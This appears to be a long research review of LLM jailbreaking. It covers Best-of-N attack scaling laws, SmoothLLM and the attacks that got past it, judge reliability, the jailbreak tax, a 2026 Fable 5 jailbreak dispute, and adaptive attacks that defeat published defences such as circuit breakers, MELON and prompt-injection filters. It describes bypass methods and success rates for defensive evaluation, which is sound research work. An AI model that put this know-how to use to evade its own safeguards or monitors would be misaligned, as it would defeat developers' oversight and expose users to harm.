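| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 | 50.0 | 78.2 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 93.0 |

After 100 tries the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, though the attacker eventually succeeds on between half and all of the requests. In the Beta column, progress slows because the attacker succeeds on the easy requests first, leaving the hard ones.

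Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation against the Best-of-N data. For each request, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of tries, as the first formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests. They also proved that the distribution doesn't have to be a Beta. A density of p that behaves like $p^{b-1}$ near zero is enough to produce a power law with exponent b, and under mild conditions it is also necessary. This explains an exception in the original data, Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack had broken every request within its budget, so there was no long tail of hard requests to slow the rise.

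### Forecasting a larger attack

A developer might want to know what 10,000 tries would achieve without paying for them. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

to the success rate (ASR) over the first 1,000 tries and extended it to 10,000. When the success rate is high, the left side is nearly equal to the share of unbroken requests, so this is essentially the same power law. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates.

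Feng and colleagues needed only 100 tries per request to predict the result of 1,000. They counted the successes for each request, used the counts to estimate α, and extended the measured success rate from n tries to N:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 60% of requests break within 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 points. A simpler method was off by 12.0 points because it treated any request that survived all 100 tries as impossible to break.

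The best attack can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adversarial suffixes written by a trained model succeeded more often than random text changes when each attack had one try, but the random changes had overtaken them by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%, according to the same judge. Comparing two attacks at one try each is therefore a poor way to decide which one a persistent attacker should use.

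### Whether the curve is really a power law

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens at larger budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the share of unbroken requests can follow

$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N},$$

where C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and this is an ordinary power law. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential part eventually takes over. With a minimum of 1% per try, that part alone cuts the unbroken share to about 0.004% of its starting value after 1,000 tries. In their experiments, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent away from a power law when they added adversarial text to the requests, while the curve for a stronger GPT model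 stayed roughly straight.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, rejects the power law even for simple random changes. A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, with the exponent as its slope, but Biroli found that the exponent kept growing, from 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Some early growth is compatible with a Beta distribution, whose exponent also climbs before settling at α, but the measured exponent never settled. Biroli proposes instead that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power law.

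The paper also gives a simpler explanation for the exponential ending. Any benchmark has a limited number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the average depends on that request alone, and its chance of surviving falls exponentially. Biroli tested this by repeating the calculation on random subsets of the 400 requests. The exponential part began later in larger subsets, as expected if the benchmark's limited size causes it. This result doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because their strongest effect came from adversarial text, which Biroli didn't use.

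Biroli has the better evidence that the exponent isn't constant. Fitted to at most 100 tries on two Qwen models, the bell-curve version predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta version. But the experiments covered only open models with three to nine billion weights, and most of them added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the weights. On one model, people also agreed with the main judge on only 14% of the replies it flagged, though the bell-curve version still predicted better with a stricter judge.

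*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits another shape, an exponential curve that levels off, but it measures the attacker's computing resources and covers several kinds of attack. A power law has been accurate enough to be useful for forecasting up to ten times as many tries. If Biroli is right, it will underestimate how much the attacker can break beyond that range. The forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were already too low for the weakest models.

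### Tries that are not really different

All of these formulas assume that each try is a new attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that this wasn't true in one of their own experiments. They were testing an attack that disguises a request as a programming task, always in the same way, and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so their 100 tries were effectively one try repeated 100 times. Each stored reply was genuine, so nobody would have noticed the mistake by reading the replies.

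They raised the temperature and reran everything. As a simple check, they also recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in the corrected experiments. A low ratio doesn't always mean a mistake, because a filter that blocks every version will return the same refusal each time.

Defences can also make some tries more likely to succeed than others. On Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues compared a separate filter with SAGE, a defence that tells the chatbot to assess each request before answering it. SAGE stopped 99.8% of tries with the disguised requests and the filter stopped 95.6%, but after 100 tries per request, the attack had succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the filter.

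If the failures had been spread evenly over the requests, the filter would have failed on about 99 of them and SAGE on about 18. The filter's failures were instead concentrated on the few requests it let through, because it gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt. With SAGE, the chatbot makes a new decision on every try, which gives the attacker a new chance. The percentage of tries a defence stops therefore isn't enough to predict how it will hold up against someone who keeps trying.

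### Random changes as a defence

Random typos can also make a jailbreak fail. A GCG suffix comes from a search for one exact string, and Robey and colleagues found that small changes usually ruin it. Their unaltered suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama-2. Changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%.

Their defence, SmoothLLM, makes use of this weakness in four steps:

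1. Make N copies of the user's whole prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. In each copy, randomly insert or replace a set percentage of the characters.
3. Have the chatbot answer every copy, and use a judge to decide which answers are jailbroken.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

Like SmoothLLM, Best-of-N sends randomly altered copies of a prompt, but a Best-of-N attacker needs only one harmful answer, while an attacker facing SmoothLLM needs a majority. Suppose each altered copy has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer. An attacker who tries ten copies gets at least one harmful answer 65% of the time, but harmful answers form a majority only 0.015% of the time.

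Robey and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. They assumed that a suffix keeps working until at least k of its characters change, and then always fails. From k, the length of the prompt and the amount of alteration, they calculated s, the probability that one altered copy is harmless. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}s^t(1-s)^{N-t}.$$

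The calculation is exact, but its result is reliable only if the assumption about k holds. Real suffixes have no such sharp threshold, and a jailbreak whose meaning survives a few typos doesn't fit the assumption at all.

In 2023, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2 when it used more than six copies and random replacements. It was less effective against PAIR, which writes readable prompts. PAIR's success rate fell to about half on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it fell much further on GPT-3.5. The defense also made models less accurate on ordinary tasks. At one setting, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. A later variant used the altered copies only for the vote and answered the original prompt if the vote found it safe. This variant lost no accuracy on a test of following instructions.

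Later attacks got past SmoothLLM by relying on the meaning of the prompt. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared three attacks under three kinds of random change. It reports that PAIR's success rate fell from 76% to between 48% and 62%, and AutoDAN's from 90% to between 56% and 78%. The paper's own attack, which searches for prompts with a particular meaning instead of particular words, rose from 92% to between 96% and 100%. A majority vote can produce such an increase, because if each altered copy has a 90% chance of working, harmful responses form a majority among ten copies 99.8% of the time.

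SmoothLLM did little against an attack in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) that reasons with the chatbot over several turns. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 52% on GPT-4o and from 76% to 64% on DeepSeek-V3, and stayed at 36% on a Llama model. The test used 50 requests, so the drop on GPT-4o amounts to only two requests. An attacker can also prepare for the random changes SmoothLLM makes. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose example dialogues that still worked after random alterations, and succeeded at least 80% of the time against SmoothLLM on Llama-2.

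Researchers are still developing defences of this type, such as the one in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). But the original SmoothLLM does little against the readable jailbreaks that people share online. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion weights. The prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without SmoothLLM and 15.2% with it. The increase could be due to chance, but a developer who used SmoothLLM to stop these prompts would have had to generate several answers to every question for no benefit.

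## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Every success rate for a jailbreak depends on a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a reply gave the attacker what they wanted. A perturbation benchmark hardly needs one, because a program can check replies against known answers, such as C on a multiple-choice question. A reply to a request for bomb-making instructions might be complete, vague, half finished or confidently wrong, and the judge has to decide without an answer key and without anyone testing the instructions. Even a correct reply may do little harm if the same information is on the first page of a web search.

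### Five kinds of judge

The simplest way to decide whether an attack succeeded is to search the reply for refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count any reply without one as a success. This wrongly counts jokes, gibberish and polite changes of subject as successes. It also counts some harmful replies as refusals, such as one that opens with "I'm sorry to hear you're locked out" and then explains how to pick a neighbour's lock.

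HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests used in the Best-of-N experiments, comes with a classifier, a model trained to detect whether a reply is actually harmful. This rules out replies that are jokes or gibberish. But the classifier only labels replies as harmful or not, so if it labels a reply with two correct steps out of ten as harmful, that reply counts as much as a full set of instructions.

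Graded rubrics deal with this by giving marks. StrongREJECT, from 2024, scores how specific and how convincing a reply is. A simple rubric of this type could be

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2},$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are marks between 0 and 1 for specificity and convincingness. A vague reply with s = 0.1 and c = 0.5 scores 0.3, and a detailed one with 0.9 for both scores 0.9. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the StrongREJECT researchers found that many published attacks produced replies that complied in form but were worse than the model's answers to ordinary questions. The weak point is a detailed recipe with invented temperatures, which also scores 0.9 because it is specific and sounds convincing.

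Some researchers use a panel of models to judge whether an attack succeeded. Hagendorff and colleagues used three, and the automated campaign against Fable 5 required at least four of five judges to agree. If each of five judges wrongly counted 10% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and their mistakes were independent, at least four would make that mistake on about one harmless reply in 2,200. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the judges were probably trained on much the same text. A panel can also miss a real success. If an attacker gets an answer in an invented cipher and knows the key, all five judges may classify it as harmless nonsense.

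Human reviewers are the usual check on all of these methods, and they can overturn many verdicts, as they did for one model in Biroli's experiments. But they are slow and can judge only what they understand. A reviewer who has never worked with a factory's equipment might well mark a reply harmless when it lists dull-looking settings that would disable the factory's alarms. A proper review of dangerous chemistry or biology needs a specialist, and few studies can afford one for thousands of replies.

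### GCG with two judges

Tan and colleagues measured how much the refusal-phrase rule overstates success. They ran GCG against two small open models, repeated each attack ten times with different random seeds, and scored the replies both with refusal phrases and with GPT-4o, which decided whether a reply was harmful or broke policy. One set of requests came from AdvBench. GPT-4o had written the other, which asked for harmful code. These are the average success rates in percent:

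| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Coding | 92.7 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AdvBench | 68.7 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Coding | 80.6 | 63.4 |

On AdvBench, the rule added about 30 percentage points for both models, but for Llama on coding requests the error was 17 points. The rule therefore made the difference between the two sets of requests look half as large as it did with GPT-4o.

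The researchers also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape a dead end. By the refusal-phrase rule, its best setting raised the success rate on Llama from 68.7% to 73.6%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. The success rate as judged by GPT-4o barely changed, so an attack can get better at avoiding phrases like "I'm sorry" without getting more help from the model.

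The rule was dropped for GPT-OSS-20B because the model rarely used the standard refusal phrases in its written reasoning. GPT-4o also makes mistakes as a judge, but they don't depend on whether a model apologises.

### Seven models in a different order

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models, split equally among plain requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and disguises such as Base64.

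The main judge was Phi-4, itself one of the seven models. It labelled each reply as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused. A simpler rule counted a reply as a success if it had at least 50 characters and no refusal phrase. The table shows the percentage of successful prompts under three definitions:

| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
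| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 8.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 1.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 0.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 1.6 | 16.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the most vulnerable model by the refusal-phrase rule, the second safest by the main measure, and the safest if only fully harmful replies count. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is only about 0.4.

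Much of this arose because the rule matched refusals such as "I can't" only when they had a straight apostrophe, and some models typed a curly one. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 8B were refusals of this kind, as were 31 against Llama 3.2 3B. Excluding these refusals for both models lowers Llama 3.1 8B's rate to 21.2% and moves it from most vulnerable to fourth. The rule also counted many replies as successes when the model had failed to decode a disguised request.

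The main measure also has weaknesses. Phi-4 judged only the first 500 characters of each reply, because Niloy and Rahaman hadn't stored the rest. They decided to count partly harmful replies as successes after seeing the results. Disguised requests succeeded 62.3% of the time by this measure, but only 7.1% of the replies to them were fully harmful. A preliminary check by a person without specialist knowledge found much lower rates of harm. The study is therefore weak evidence about which of these models is safest, though it is good evidence that rankings depend on the judge.

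When people have labelled a sample of replies, a researcher can correct for a judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a share a of the real successes and a share b of the failures, and the true success rate is s, the measured rate m is

$$m = as + b(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{m-b}{a-b}.$$

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a measured rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of about 14%. The correction assumes that a and b are the same for every model. That assumption failed badly in the apostrophe example, where all 80 identified errors came from two of the seven models. A correction based on the average would have left those two looking too weak and the other five too strong.

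### Whether the help is any good

A judge that reads a reply can't easily tell whether the advice would work. Some researchers get around this by attacking models on harmless questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues made models refuse subjects such as mathematics, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

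$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{plain}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{plain}}}.$$

$A_{\text{plain}}$ is the model's accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse, and $A_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy under attack. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the jailbreak tax is 25%.

"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured what share of their accuracy the models lost when jailbroken. The loss was close to zero for many-shot jailbreaking but over 90% for methods such as PAIR and TAP, in which another model rewrites the request. A high success rate for PAIR could therefore mean that the model agreed to help but gave mostly useless answers.

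*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, found much smaller losses in the strongest model it tested. The researchers tested five Claude models on harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, applying 28 jailbreaks to the questions. They tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, since a determined attacker would look for the best way to ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with its reasoning set to maximum.

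The results are compatible, because the loss depends on both the attack and the model. A program that rewrites a maths problem can easily change the problem, as TAP's attacker did with some requests. The newer study's jailbreaks put the original question inside a fixed template or cipher, so a model that could read the prompt still had all the information. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers caused a loss of less than 10% in every model above Haiku, which fits the older finding that some attacks cause almost no loss.

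The performance lost to a jailbreak also depends on the task. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test, a subset of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on a longer agentic task. So jailbreaks that cause small losses on exam questions may cause larger ones when someone wants the model to do a whole project.

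A jailbreak that preserves a model's abilities is still useless to an attacker if a filter blocks the prompt. The researchers separately tested whether jailbreaks could get 25 harmful biology prompts past the filter that Anthropic had deployed around three of the models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks almost never did. An attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which queries the filter repeatedly to build a string that goes in front of the question, got past it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. A cipher based on Fibonacci numbers got through 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. Developers therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

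### Why success rates from different papers rarely match

The same attack on the same model can have very different success rates. Tan and colleagues measured rates from 39.9% to 80.6% for GCG on Llama 3.2 1B, depending on the requests and the judge. GCG's reported rates on Llama-2 varied even more between papers.

The requests differ in difficulty, and a model may answer some of them without any attack, as GPT-3.5 did in Shen and colleagues' tests. A paper that reports only the success rate with a jailbreak counts those answers as successes for the attack.

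The number of tries matters just as much. Niloy and Rahaman sent each prompt once, and Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 versions.

A judge's false positives inflate the measured success rate much more when an attack gets many tries per request. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, this adds at most one percentage point to the success rate with one try per request. With 100 tries, a request that draws only harmless replies still has a 63% chance of being counted as a success, if the judge's errors are independent. Studies that allow many tries therefore need a judge with a much lower false-positive rate, or someone to check the successes by hand.

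A comparison of two attacks is reasonably reliable when one team runs both with the same requests, budget and judge. When the results come from separate papers, the best remedy is to obtain the full replies and score them all again in the same way.

### Breadth and cost

A single success rate doesn't measure universality, which is whether one prompt works across many requests. An attack that gets answers to half of a mixed set of requests might use a different prompt for each one, or it might use a single prompt that works on every request in one area. The single prompt is much more useful to someone planning a long project, because they don't have to search for a new one at every step. Testers must still decide how many requests a universal prompt has to work on and how good the answers have to be, so a jailbreak that is universal under one definition may not be under another.

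Cost per jailbreak is the total spent, including on failures, divided by the number of successes. If an attacker spends $1 on each of 200 requests and ten succeed, each jailbreak costs $20. Reporting this figure makes it harder to hide a huge number of tries. FAR.AI, a research organisation, includes costs in its leaderboard of AI security. For a universal jailbreak, the cost per answer depends on how often the attacker reuses it. If finding one costs $20,000, each answer costs $4 when the attacker uses it for 5,000 questions, or $20,000 when they use it for only one.

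Neither measure accounts for how much harm an answer could do. This mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how seriously to take one reported jailbreak.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past those safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

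The most detailed outside account of the method comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and it refused to review the code for security issues. It did fix the code when asked, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts to test the fixes. Amazon's concerns centred on "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, according to people familiar with the concerns who spoke to Axios for *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Defenders use these programs to understand a weakness, but attackers can use them as a starting point.

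The government's case was that someone had got past the safeguards of a model with dangerous abilities. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". An official said the government hadn't treated other companies' models the same way because, in its view, none of them exceeded the level Mythos had reached.

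Anthropic judged the jailbreak by how much it unlocked and whether weaker models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company called the jailbreak "narrow" and "non-universal". It defined a universal jailbreak as one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, and said no tester had found one. It also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all frontier model releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

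By the end of June, Anthropic had put the finding in a still milder category. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A "minor" jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin, a "narrow harmful" one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, and all eight could.

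Moussouris went further and said it wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model to fix code and test the fix. That is a fair description of the request, but Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws when asked directly, then dealt with them when asked to fix the code. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the safeguards should have blocked this work or had blocked the direct request only by chance.

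Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the finding down, and Moussouris, who opposed the controls, had received the report from Anthropic. Still, the test on eight other models is strong evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the method could do. A few demonstrations on simple flaws show only the minimum a jailbreak can achieve, and the same wording might have worked on harder targets that only Mythos could handle. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government never published the evidence for its view.

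The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised this in their discussions.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how the filter would handle a new one. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints about restrictions on coding and basic biology. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse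 for defenders.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On the public evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for new capability and fairly low for ease of use, since it took several manual steps. It would score high for discoverability, because almost any programmer might ask a model to fix some code. Its breadth is the hardest to score, because it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone tried the method on more difficult targets.

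## Testing defences with fixed and adaptive attacks

Many tests of defences, including Anthropic's test of Fable 5's new filter, use fixed attacks, which existed before the defence did. In an adaptive test, the attacker keeps changing the attack until it gets past the defence. Defences of every common type have done very well against fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

### Filters on improbable text

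GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to block text that a language model rates as very improbable. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, calculated the logarithm of each prompt's perplexity,

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}),$$

where |X| is the number of tokens, and blocked any prompt above a threshold. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the result is 3.9. If every token has a probability of 1/1,000, it is 6.9. Adding 20 of the rarer tokens to 80 of the ordinary ones raises the average only to 4.5, so the researchers also tried checking ten tokens at a time.

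The filter's threshold was just high enough to let through every plain request in AdvBench. At that setting, the filter caught almost every GCG prompt on five chatbots. The ten-token version also blocked about 9% of ordinary harmless prompts, which is far too many for a public chatbot.

To attack their own filter, Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss, so that the search would look for suffixes that were both effective and natural. Even at the highest perplexity weighting at which the attack was still useful, only about 20% of suffixes passed the ten-token check. They attributed this to weak search methods and warned that better ones might appear. AutoDAN soon produced prompts with much lower perplexity, and Chen and colleagues' modified GCG later got past a filter of this type almost every time. Jain and colleagues' 2023 test was adaptive, but the attack was too weak to reveal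 much about the filter.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can also train a model to refuse attacks. For image classifiers, the training software makes new adversarial pictures at every step, because each picture takes only a few gradient calculations. A GCG suffix can take hours to generate, so Jain and colleagues trained on harmful prompts written by human red-teamers instead. On one model, this reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but the rate for requests with GCG suffixes only fell from 96% to 95%.

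Training against GCG works better, though mainly against GCG. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mistral model trained this way with an ordinary Mistral chatbot. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the trained model and 88.7% of requests to the ordinary one. For PAIR, which writes readable prompts, the rates were 59.9% and 69.5%. The two models also differed in other parts of their training, but that is unlikely to explain why GCG's success rate fell so much more than PAIR's.

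### Circuit breakers

The same paper proposed a defence that doesn't depend on recognising attacks. Whatever the prompt, a successful jailbreak ends with the model writing something harmful, so the researchers tried to disrupt the activations that accompany harmful text. They trained a small set of extra weights with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \|\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}\|_2.$$

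Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ are the activations for the same text before and after the change. Training keeps the activations for harmless text as they were but pushes the new activations for harmful text to be at right angles to the old ones, so the model can no longer continue that text sensibly.

This is the defence called RR that Scale AI's red-teamers attacked. In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, it had cut the average success rate across plain requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%. The later results are much worse:

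| Test of circuit breakers | Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, June 2024 | Nine kinds, including GCG and PAIR | 9.6 at most |
| Schwinn, July 2024 | Improved attack on token embeddings | 100 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Red-teamers with 30 minutes each | 51.7 |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 10,000 random versions | 52 |
| Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 100 |

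Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, needed only a few simple changes to an attack that the original paper had tried. The attack alters the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, which nobody can do from a chat window. Schwinn warned that the result might not carry over to ordinary jailbreaks. The other three tests used text that anyone could type.

JBShield, another defence based on activations, blocks a prompt if it finds signs of both a harmful subject and a jailbreak. Its developers reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B even for a version of GCG modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) modified GCG differently and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then designed a replacement that held their best attack to a 7% success rate and made it use 13 times the resources. That is encouraging, but like JBShield's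 original result, it comes from developers testing their own defence with their own adaptive attack.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, and they checked the successes by hand. The attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

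Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and instructs the model to respect the difference. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore planted instructions, but its reported attack success rate of 2% rose to 96% under adaptive attack. Of four separate filters that look for attacks in the text, three were bypassed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

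An attacker doesn't always need to know how a defence works to defeat it. The defence MELON runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model tries to take the same action both times, planted text must have caused it. The search for attack text succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some of the text it tried happened to trigger the action only in the first run. It succeeded 95% of the time with full information about MELON.

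Only two of the 12 defences, circuit breakers and a protective prompt, were mainly designed to stop jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, so the study is stronger evidence about prompt injections than about jailbreaks. The search used to attack the filters also had access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often wouldn't have. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the 12.

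The size of the drop also depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. These rates are well below those that Nasr and colleagues reached, so a moderate success rate in one adaptive test doesn't mean that a better attacker would get the same result.

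Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. This is still the right measure for a public chatbot, which has to withstand everyone who tries to break it.

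### Why a saved list of attacks misleads

Many developers test a defence on a list of old jailbreaks. Write L(D, a) = 1 if prompt a gets past defence D and 0 if it doesn't. With one saved prompt $a_i$ for each of n requests, the two success rates are

$$\text{fixed: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L(D, a_i), \qquad \text{adaptive: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_{a \in A_i(D)} L(D,a),$$

where $A_i(D)$ is the set of prompts an attacker tries for request i. That set depends on D, but the saved prompts don't, any more than the typos in a perturbation benchmark depend on the chatbot. Blocking exact copies of the saved prompts would be enough to bring the fixed rate down to zero.

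Real defences are rarely that crude, but developers who train or tune a defence on public attacks can end up with something similar. Nasr and colleagues say that when a defence's only evidence is that public benchmark attacks almost never succeed against it, it often turns out to be one of the easiest to break. Attackers look for new jailbreaks when a defence blocks the old ones, whereas users don't start making new typos because a chatbot has learned to handle the old ones. Testing a defence on old jailbreaks therefore measures only how well it stops people who copy them. Filters are useful against those people, as Nasr and colleagues accept.

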